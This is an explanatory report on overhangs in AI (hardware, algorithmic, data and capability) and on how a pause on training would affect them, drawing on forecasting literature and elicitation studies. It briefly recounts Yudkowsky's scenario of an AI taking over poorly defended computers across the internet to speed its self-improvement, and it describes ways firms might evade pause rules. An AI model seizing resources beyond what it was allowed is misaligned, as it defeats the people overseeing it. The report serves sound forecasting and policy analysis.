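# Algorithmic, data and capability overhangs in AI

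## What an overhang is and how the word spread beyond hardware

In AI, an overhang is a stock of something useful that has built up unused and that developers could quickly put to work. The term originally referred to computing hardware. If chips keep getting cheaper for decades before anyone works out how to program a machine with general intelligence, the world will already have enough chips to run a great many copies of the program when someone does. Writers have since applied the word to methods, data, money, and abilities that AI models have but rarely show. Overhangs matter to forecasters because progress can be much faster when the ingredients are already available than when developers have to wait for each one. They also matter to policymakers because a rule that slows AI down may let an overhang grow.

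AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines a hardware overhang in a short reference page, *Hardware overhang* (2018), as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone has developed the software for them. If the owners of that hardware use it for AI, there will probably be many powerful systems almost as soon as there is one. AI Impacts also describes the reverse case, in which the software is developed while suitable hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare.

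Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using a huge set of examples, until the network's output is good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which was about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, the text-writing model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Each use of the finished model takes far less computation. Users steer the model by prompting, which means writing the instructions and examples it receives as input. Engineers can also put a scaffold around it, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task.

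Better methods can reach the same performance with less compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the compute required for a given level of performance. It combines better methods, better chips and bigger budgets into one figure, "effective compute", which it estimates grows about tenfold a year. Chip manufacturing has historically contributed a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so on these numbers most of the growth comes from spending and methods.

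### The common pattern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Any of them can get ahead of the others, and each has an overhang named after it. A capability overhang differs because the surplus is in the finished model.

| Variant | What is in surplus | What is missing | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
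| Hardware overhang (compute overhang) | More computing hardware than current AI software uses | Software good enough for powerful AI | A working program that people can copy onto existing machines |
| Algorithmic overhang | Better methods, known or within reach, that the largest training runs do not yet use | The compute, money or permission to use them at full scale | A large training run that includes them |
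| Data overhang (content overhang) | Text, records or generated training material that no model has learned from | A system able to learn from it, or access to it | A training run, or a model that can read and absorb it |
| Capability overhang | Abilities that a trained model already has | A way of getting the model to show them | A better prompt, a scaffold, extra computation or light further training |

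In every row, the slow step, such as building the chips or writing the text, is already done, and the remaining step is comparatively quick. A breakthrough that needed a new kind of chip would have no hardware overhang behind it, because factories would first have to make the chips. The size of the stock limits how far a sudden advance can go, while the speed of the advance depends on how easily people can access and use the stock.

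### Why an overhang could speed up progress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave overhangs a place in a general account of speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His question was how long it would take to get from a machine with human-level intelligence to one far beyond it. "Fast" meant minutes to days, "moderate" months or years, and "slow" decades or centuries. The notes of an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, set out the relation that he used:

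**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that people, and eventually the system itself, put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each bit of improvement takes.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of an overhang. A team puts in 100 units of effort a month, and each point of improvement takes 50 units, so the system gains 2 points a month. Then the team finds a version of the program that improves when it runs on more machines, which are available to buy. Each point now takes 5 units of effort. With the same effort as before, the team gains 20 points a month until it runs out of machines to buy, and then each point takes more effort again.

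This is why Bostrom thought that hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. He said something similar about the writing that civilisation has already produced, and about algorithms if one last insight arrives after everything else is ready. He also expected the numerator to grow, since interest and investment would rise as machines neared human level, and past a certain point the machine would do most of the work of improving itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate transition was likely.

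*Superintelligence 6* marks the relation as true by definition, so any prediction depends on claims about how the two quantities will change. Participants in the reading group doubted those claims, and one of their objections challenges the idea of an overhang itself. Developers use whatever works, so if spare hardware is cheap and helpful, they should have used it before reaching human-level AI. The easy gains, which come only once, would then already be gone. Another participant replied that the ability to use a resource might appear all at once, so that a system just below some threshold gets nothing from it. But the threshold then needs explaining, as the same participant conceded, and the overhang cannot explain it.

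The objection narrows the idea without refuting it. Anyone who claims there is an overhang needs to explain why the stock has gone unused. Sometimes there is a good reason. A law might forbid large training runs, a program might fail completely until its last part is in place, or nobody may have noticed that a method works.

### From spare chips to spare money

Early writers were mostly thinking of hardware. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a large number of them. Yudkowsky allowed that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, but that would still cut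 fifty years to five, and every later improvement would also benefit from the larger pool of machines.

He also saw an overhang in processor speed. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. He added that a "still subtler kind" was people's failure to make efficient use of experimental data they had already gathered, so the idea was extended to data almost as early as it was applied to hardware.

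Two years later the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg based an argument about timing on it, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in his blog post *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run close to the limit of what its builders can afford. That leaves little computing power for extra copies, and further growth can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough, so when the software arrives there is enough computing power to run many copies, or very fast ones. The transition should therefore be gradual if human-level AI arrives early and abrupt if it arrives late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

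The two men suspected that software was the limit, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and machine intelligence had grown nowhere near as much. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described the software-limited case to a general audience and called it "computing overhang". In this scenario, copies of the first human-level AI spread across cheap hardware, soon outnumber humans, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster than they do.

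In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, applied the idea to budgets instead of chips. His *Are We in an AI Overhang?* argued that companies could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence, and had not done so because they didn't realise it was possible until GPT-3 showed them. Jones estimated that GPT-3 took about $5 million of computing to train, and maybe another $10 million in labour. He also estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion a year in total. A model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 might cost $1 billion or more, or roughly one percent of that total. He expected projects on this scale at Google, Facebook and similar firms, on timelines "measured in months".

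Here the stock is money and the missing element is conviction. This fits the pattern well enough, except that money has to buy chips before it can train anything. Jones recognised this and acknowledged that raising chip production within months would be hard. He estimated that the chips used for GPT-3 came to about one percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a project a hundred times larger would have taken a whole quarter's worth, and several at once could have used up the supply.

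No such project had appeared nine months later, when Jones, in the comments to *Are we in an AI overhang?*, called his post "shrill" and said that events had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed that his alarm at GPT-3 was typical, when it was unusual. He still believed in the overhang, meaning that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled the money had been much harder than he expected. About two years after the post, Gwern, a pseudonymous AI commentator, wrote in the same thread that Google's two AI laboratories had by then moved enormously towards large-scale training. Jones seems to have been right that much larger budgets were possible but wrong about how soon they would come.

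Gwern had made a different point in that discussion, which complicates Sandberg's division. A neural network costs millions of times more to create than to run. By Jones's rough figures, a dollar buys 500 pages of output, so the $5 million that trained GPT-3 would pay for 2.5 billion pages. Anyone with enough machines to train a human-level network therefore has enough to run many copies as soon as training ends, even if hardware had been the bottleneck. Gwern called this the "neural net overhang". It weakens the case for expecting an early arrival to be gentle. How much depends on the computation each copy uses, and a model that reasons at length before it answers uses much more than GPT-3 did.

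### One word, several meanings

By this time, definitions of "overhang" varied. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry that dates back to 2012, applies the term when new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. This definition emphasises the jump in efficiency, while AI Impacts emphasises the number of systems that could run. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) requires only an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI. The main risk it describes is that more organisations, including small and poorly funded ones, could afford to build a superintelligence.

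Other people use "compute overhang" to mean that developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger, which is close to what Jones had in mind. Still others mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists somewhere in the world. That last sense is hard to use because the amount of hardware needed depends on the methods, and good enough methods would need very little. The term has no agreed definition, so two people can argue about whether an overhang exists while meaning different things by it.

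"Algorithmic overhang" is even more problematic because people have used it for two opposite situations. In the autumn of 2021, the LessWrong author lsusr published *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*. lsusr predicted that neural networks of the current type would never outdo the human brain in every domain, however large they grew, because they learn too inefficiently from data. lsusr thought the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm that could be described in a handful of scientific papers, and predicted that within ten years of getting such algorithms to scale, a venture-funded start-up would be able to run them at a level beyond the smartest human alive.

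In that picture the hardware is more or less ready and the algorithm is missing, which others called a hardware overhang. A commenter pointed out that the post that had prompted lsusr to publish used "hardware overhang" for the same situation, and that either label was defensible but using both was not. Lsusr accepted the correction and settled on "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang". The mistake is easy to make because a hardware overhang is named after what is in surplus, and lsusr had named it after what was missing.

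In this report, the word before "overhang" names the surplus. A hardware or compute overhang, as AI Impacts uses the term, is spare hardware available for software that has not yet been developed. An algorithmic overhang is a surplus of better methods that researchers know, or could soon find, but that the largest training runs do not yet use. This is the reverse of lsusr's usage. An algorithmic overhang can build up whenever research continues while large training runs do not, so it is relevant, along with spare hardware, to the debate over pausing AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) traces one form of the worry about overhangs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could allow very fast progress once the agreement ends.

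"Capability overhang" also has two meanings. Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, used it in December 2025 for abilities that are discovered when someone finds the right way to draw them out, which is called elicitation. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* prefers "elicitation overhang" for much the same thing. OpenAI now uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what its models can do and what people and firms do with them. Tom Reed, in his summary of a recorded interview, calls this gap a "product overhang". This report uses "capability overhang" in the older sense of abilities not yet elicited, and calls the gap between known abilities and actual use the adoption gap. A better prompt can close a capability overhang in an afternoon, but an adoption gap can last for years after the model's abilities are well known.

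## Algorithmic and data overhangs, and what a pause would do to them

Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years but still allow research on methods. Researchers keep improving their methods on smaller machines, but nobody may use the improvements in a large model, so an algorithmic overhang builds up. When the ban ends, a developer can train a model as large as the last one trained before the ban, using three years of improvements in methods.

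The size of the jump depends on three numbers. Let the compute needed for a given performance halve every *h* months, let the pause last *m* months, and let *s* be the speed of research during the pause as a fraction of its earlier speed. The first large run after the pause then does as well as an old-style run with this many times more compute:

**gain = 2^(s × m ÷ h)**

With a halving time of eight months, three years of research at full speed yield a gain of 2^4.5, or about 23 times. If research slows to half speed, the exponent also halves, and the gain is only about 5 times.

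A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources on language models, which give halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But other ways of measuring give very different rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 1.5 times a year for small training runs to 10 times a year for everything that goes into building a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the gains from 2012 to 2023 and gets about 2.1 times a year. The rate falls to about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model are held fixed, according to Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

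| What the rate covers | Gain per year | Three years at full speed | Three years at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | 1.5 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Reconstructed gains, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 5 times |
| Everything that goes into a model, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 43 times | 7 times |
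| Everything that goes into a model, higher estimate | 10 times | 1,000 times | 32 times |

Because the gains compound, small differences in the estimated yearly rate lead to very large differences in the estimated overhang. The rate for fixed data and model size is probably the best one to use for a pause that limits the size of training runs, and it gives a roughly fourfold jump.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, gives the highest figures. It estimates that once somebody has reached a level of ability, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages. A commenter objected that a few models drove the result, among them Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so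 later models beat them easily. The estimate is still useful for judging how fast followers catch up, but it would be a mistake to put 60 into the formula above, because during a pause there would be no inefficient new leader to catch up with.

Spare chips would add to the jump. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, there would be 36 times as much hardware after three years. Combined with a 23-fold gain from better methods, this would give the largest possible run about 800 times as much effective compute as before. If a ban still allowed runs as large as the biggest existing ones, developers would use new methods as they appeared, so most of the overhang would be in hardware.

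Without a pause, though, developers would have had the same methods and chips sooner. In this simple model, the jump takes them back towards the path they would have followed anyway. The objection to overhangs is that developers would make this progress in months instead of years.

### Whether methods improve without large runs

So far *s* has been a guess, and it could be close to zero if researchers need large runs to make progress. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divided advances in method into those that help even small models and those that help only with a lot of compute. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a tenth of the full size. Three advances that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the network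 design behind nearly all current language models, reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances that require a lot of compute account for perhaps 99 percent of all the gains so far.

Some of these would have been easy to miss. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, came out in 2019, but researchers tried it mainly on models too small to be short of memory, so it looked unremarkable until models grew. Josephson experimented on one small model, so he relied heavily on the published literature to sort methods into the two groups. He did not look at the training that follows the main run.

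Gundlach and colleagues tested models of different sizes to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and found that most were worth less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. Because improvements overlap, multiplying the gains from a list of promising methods will overestimate an overhang.

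Then they compared the two designs as the models grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2023 compute budgets, it would need around 350 times as much, though that is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data had a similar but smaller effect. Together, the switch to transformers and the better rule made up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is clear enough that a good part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from running the same algorithms on bigger machines.

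This also affects which baseline to use. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of transformer models, all with the same modification, improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. The overhang after a pause should be measured from the last model before it, but most published rates use a much older baseline. The 23-fold figure is therefore likely to be too high for a pause that actually holds compute constant. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because researchers may not recognise a method that only works at scale.

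The philosopher and forecaster Tom Davidson takes the other side in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His question is how much a flood of AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, and the formula he examines also works for a pause:

**pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here K is compute for experiments and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, with both set to 1 today. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, unlimited thinking with no extra compute can raise the pace of research to at most 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's. Studies of other industries suggest values of ρ that put this limit between about 2 and 100. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing, and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which gives a limit of at least 32.

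Two of his reasons bear directly on a pause. First, better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the number of experiments grows even when the number of chips does not. Second, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of compute over the past decade, so experiments close to their size have become much rarer, yet progress did not slow down. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is huge compared with a few years ago and large enough to reveal many of the methods that need scale.

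The two views seem closer than they sound. Both leave room for progress without frontier runs, as long as researchers keep reasonably large computers, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on what it allows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90. A rule that banned only the final runs would hardly affect the experiments. If a rule instead cut experimental compute to a tenth and left the number of researchers unchanged, Davidson's formula gives between a quarter and a third of the old pace for any ρ from −0.4 to 0. Three years at that pace, with the eight-month halving time, would produce a jump of only two or three times.

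A pause would also interrupt a feedback loop. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, better methods make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help to find better methods. If nobody may train the better system, researchers can use only the AI they already have, though that could still help a lot. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI doing AI research could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year on existing hardware. If he is right, a pause that did not restrict automated research would be a poor safeguard.

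### When data is the limit

Better algorithms are no use to a developer who has run out of things to train on. A crude formula makes the point:

**size of useful run = min(algorithms × compute, data)**

The right-hand side is the smaller of two quantities, both measured by the size of run they could support. Suppose that before a pause, algorithms and compute could support a run of 100, and the available data could support one of 150. Three years later, the algorithms are 23 times better, so algorithms and compute could support a run of 2,300. If nobody has collected more data, the data still limits the useful run to 150, so the 23-fold overhang makes the useful run only 50% larger than it was before the pause.

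Real inputs are less rigid than this. Cunningham and colleagues note that scarce data might hold back AI. They also note that some researchers think most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data, which would raise both quantities together. Still, anyone who claims there is an algorithmic overhang should also make a claim about data.

Bostrom's content overhang is the opposite case, in which the surplus is data. In *Superintelligence* he suggested that a machine with human-level intelligence that could read very fast would learn a great deal quickly if it were given access to the internet. The reading group's objection to spare hardware applied here too, because such a machine would presumably have read most of the internet by the time it reached human level.

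The development of language models supports the readers' view. Models get most of their knowledge and skill from initial training on huge amounts of web text, and developers had used much of the public web while the models still made elementary mistakes. Bostrom was right that the text was readily available, but developers used it to build the system, so it was no longer an untapped resource when the system arrived. The remaining material is mostly inaccessible to models, such as company records, private correspondence and knowledge that nobody has written down. New permissions could release some of it quickly, though the law and the owners restrict access more than any lack of intelligence does.

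The newer kind of data overhang consists of AI-generated material. A model can attempt thousands of programming problems while a test program checks the answers, and the developer can keep the correct attempts to train the next model. This process doesn't require a large training run, so it could continue throughout a pause. In the example above, a firm that built up its data from 150 to 2,000 could use almost all of the algorithmic overhang on the first day after the ban.

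The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raised this possibility in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about limiting the speed of automated AI development. Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause during which AI companies must spend all their compute on serving customers. According to the paper, the biggest pitfalls are that companies might "frontload data generation" for later use and that human researchers would continue to make models cheaper to run.

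A second proposal would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the companies publish. That leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute would. A company might get around the rule by having an outside firm generate training data and send back the graded results, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers produce, with auditors inside the companies to check.

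These rules aim to prevent the stockpile from being created, but their effectiveness depends on auditing. A file of solved problems is far easier to hide than a data centre, and an outside firm could generate one for its own purposes and try to sell it after the pause ended.

### The argument against pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists an overhang among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If work on hardware and algorithms continues during the pause, he writes, ending it could bring "explosive advances" that are riskier than steady progress. Society would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and by then no government could control the models.

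He does support some pauses. His calculations weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against the deaths from disease and ageing that advanced AI might prevent, and often favour moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers would learn most about safety at that stage, because they would have the actual system to study. At the eight-month halving time, a six-month pause creates an algorithmic overhang of only 1.7 times, so the objection is much weaker against the pause he favours than against a long one. It still has some force, because AI might by then be doing much of the research, and the old halving time might no longer apply.

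A long pause leads to a sudden jump only if several other conditions hold. One is that developers can catch up afterwards. They learn from each large training run how to do the next, so a company that has trained nothing big for three years may find that a run ten times larger fails in ways no small experiment would have revealed. After a pause, the company could return immediately to the trend it was on before, or it could resume from where it stopped and progress at the old speed. The outcome would presumably fall between these extremes, but there is little evidence about where.

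The restriction also has to end abruptly, or somebody has to evade it. A limit that rose slightly every few months would release the stock gradually, and one that stayed in force would not release it at all. An abrupt end is most likely when the rule depends on an agreement between rivals. The AI Futures Project says that a pause within the United States might gain a year before China caught up, whereas an international one could last for decades, which is why its warning about idle compute is mainly about international agreements.

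There are few clear historical examples of this pattern. The land speed record for cars probably comes closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. Records then rose very fast for two years but stalled again without quite reaching the earlier trend. American shipyards built aircraft carriers very quickly after the interwar naval treaties lapsed, but the demands of the war are enough to explain that. In nuclear power, where regulation made reactors more expensive from the 1970s on, even enthusiasts for deregulation expect costs to return only to about their 1960s level, not to fall to where the earlier downward trend would have taken them by now.

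Catching up might be rare for several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, American biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the moratorium the following year. Investors and skilled people also drift away from a field that may stay closed. And where the banned technology is the main use for an input, progress on the input slows too. Airlines and air forces paid for jet engines, but AI is a major market for the most advanced chips, so a pause would weaken the case for building more of them.

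All this evidence is by analogy, and most of it concerns physical inputs. Algorithms differ because a few hundred people with modest computers can keep improving them, and the results are almost free to copy. Algorithms are therefore more likely than anything else in AI to build up quietly during a pause.

Another worry is that a limit on compute might change what researchers look for. While they can count on bigger machines every year, they may neglect difficult ideas that would save a great deal of compute, and a limit would give them a reason to try those ideas. If some also worked well on large machines, the training run after the pause could be ahead of the old trend. The usual reply is that companies already badly want such savings and have no obvious reason to ignore them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with restricted access to advanced chips, offers some support for the worry. By Josephson's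 figures, the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million, on more powerful chips, for a Llama model. But DeepSeek's most valuable methods were among those that work best at scale, and it had enough hardware to discover this.

The most direct remedy is to restrict research as well. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If the ban held, neither stock would grow much. The AI Futures Project proposes a milder option, letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow the research. In an international agreement, the group would also make all AI research public, so that nobody gained an advantage by doing it. But everyone would then have the improvements if the agreement failed.

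Bans on research are hard to enforce, and Bostrom warns that the measures needed to enforce a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction. How extensive those measures must be depends on whether researchers need large amounts of compute to improve algorithms. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains show up only on large machines, a limit on compute already blocks most of the research that matters, and inspectors could concentrate on data centres. They would also have to watch the researchers if, as Davidson argues, small experiments are enough.

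## Capability overhang: abilities that trained models have but do not show

A capability overhang takes the fewest resources to release of any kind of overhang, because it doesn't require training a new model from scratch. It is also very hard to measure, because nobody can list everything a model might do if prompted the right way.

Any measurement has to start from a budget. For one model, one kind of task and an agreed set of methods:

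**capability overhang = best score reachable within the budget − score with the methods in use**

The methods may include prompts, scaffolds, repeated attempts and light further training. In an invented example, a model solves 30 percent of a set of problems when a user simply asks. The best prompt anyone can find raises this to 45 percent at about the same cost. A hundred attempts at each problem, with a program to check them, raise it to 60 percent, and some extra training raises it to 70. The overhang is 15, 30 or 40 points, depending on how much one spends.

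Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, formally define the best reachable score when the method is further training. This score, which they call reachability, is the highest expected score that any permitted training procedure can attain from a given starting point within the budget. They compared two copies of OLMo, an open language model, saved at different points in its training. Both copies got 3.5 percent of a set of generated arithmetic problems right, so an ordinary test would have rated them equal. After the same kind of further training, the best run from one copy reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent.

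Testing a claim about latent ability requires limits on the methods used to draw it out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random output would eventually include a correct solution. The chance of randomly producing one particular 100-token solution from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is about one in 10^470 per attempt. Unlimited training could teach the skill to an untrained network, and an unlimited prompt could contain the answer, so success with either would not show that the model already had the ability. A test therefore has to limit both the information a method supplies and the computation it uses.

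### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In the summer of 2020, Gwern found unused abilities in GPT-3. People kept posting tasks that GPT-3 had failed, and Gwern repeatedly got it to succeed by changing the prompt or the settings. On one test of word meanings, GPT-3's published score was below chance, but better prompts raised the score above 70 percent. Arithmetic improved greatly when users put commas in long numbers, because of the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens. For translation from French, a prompt with ten worked examples did worse than one with just the labels "French:" and "English:", apparently because GPT-3 continued the examples as if they were a story.

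Gwern concluded that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". One good answer shows that a model has the knowledge, if luck is unlikely to explain it, but a bad answer may only mean that the prompt was bad. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern therefore thought that GPT-3's benchmark scores understated what it could do.

This is right, but it gives testers no point at which to stop, because no number of failed prompts can prove that every prompt would fail. Testers can instead ask whether an ability can be found within a set number of prompts. If a thousand varied prompts fail, they can reasonably say that the ability is not available within that limit. Gwern used a similar measure for poetry, the number of poems one had to read to find a good one, which was 50 to 100 with GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3.

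Jack Clark was using "capability overhang" for such hidden abilities by the end of 2022, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He wrote in his newsletter that models were far more capable than people thought and that the techniques for exploring them were "very juvenile". In March 2023 he applied the phrase to GPT-4, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Clark thought that OpenAI and its partners did not know everything GPT-4 could do when they released it, and so could not know all the ways it could be misused.

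### One added sentence, and a search

The best-known demonstration came a few months before ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question and let a version of GPT-3 write out its reasoning. They then gave the model that reasoning and asked for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on the harder school problems of GSM8K. The usual explanation is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it build on intermediate results.

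The sentence did not help with problems that need only one step. On a test of common sense, accuracy fell slightly, from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt used for comparison. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But when Kojima and colleagues used the plainer prompt "The answer is", the model got 54.3 percent without any reasoning, so nearly all of the apparent gain was due to a poorly worded comparison prompt.

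A year later, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a scaffold. Its main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 succeeded 7.3 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 4 percent with step-by-step reasoning. About 60 percent of the step-by-step attempts had gone wrong by the end of the first equation, and the model carried on from there.

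The scaffold let GPT-4 abandon bad starts. At each of three steps, the scaffold prompted the model for possible next equations, had it rate each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best candidates. The success rate was 45 percent with one candidate kept per step and 74 percent with five.

It isn't clear how much of this ability belongs to GPT-4. GPT-4 proposed the moves and judged which were promising, but an ordinary program ran the search, and an ordinary program could solve every one of these puzzles without AI by trying all the combinations. The 74 percent therefore describes the whole system. It is still the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what people could do with GPT-4.

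### Measuring the gains in training compute

A gain of 61 points on MultiArith and a gain of 70 points on the Game of 24 are hard to compare, because one test may be much easier to improve on than the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute. Let C be the compute used to train a model, and let C′ be the compute that would be needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. Then:

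**compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

One of their cases uses a verifier, a second model trained to judge whether a solution is correct. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and the verifier picked one. This did better than a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters that answered directly. Both GPT-3 models had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the verifier helped as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, which is slightly conservative because the larger model was 29 times the size of the smaller one. Training the verifier took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but using it made each answer take 200 times as much compute.

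When no larger model matches the improved one's performance, the researchers estimate the gain by interpolation. On another maths test, using 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better training method is equivalent to using about 8 times more training compute (200^(8/20)).

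Most of the improvements surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. The further training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
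| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | From no gain to over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on one maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent scaffold that searches and reflects | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |

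These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used had reason to pick tests that favored their methods. Some of the models were also poorly matched to their compute, which inflated the estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning. When Davidson and colleagues repeated that estimate with newer models, the gain was smaller.

A very large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. Their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test for training on scientific text combined with a majority vote among answers, a figure that is hard to take literally. They also expect diminishing returns when developers combine several improvements, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for training methods.

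Some of the gains in the table probably did not come from an overhang. A prompt that asks for reasoning supplies almost no new information, but a model trained on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers may have learned mathematics that it could not have produced before.

### Whether further training reveals abilities or creates them

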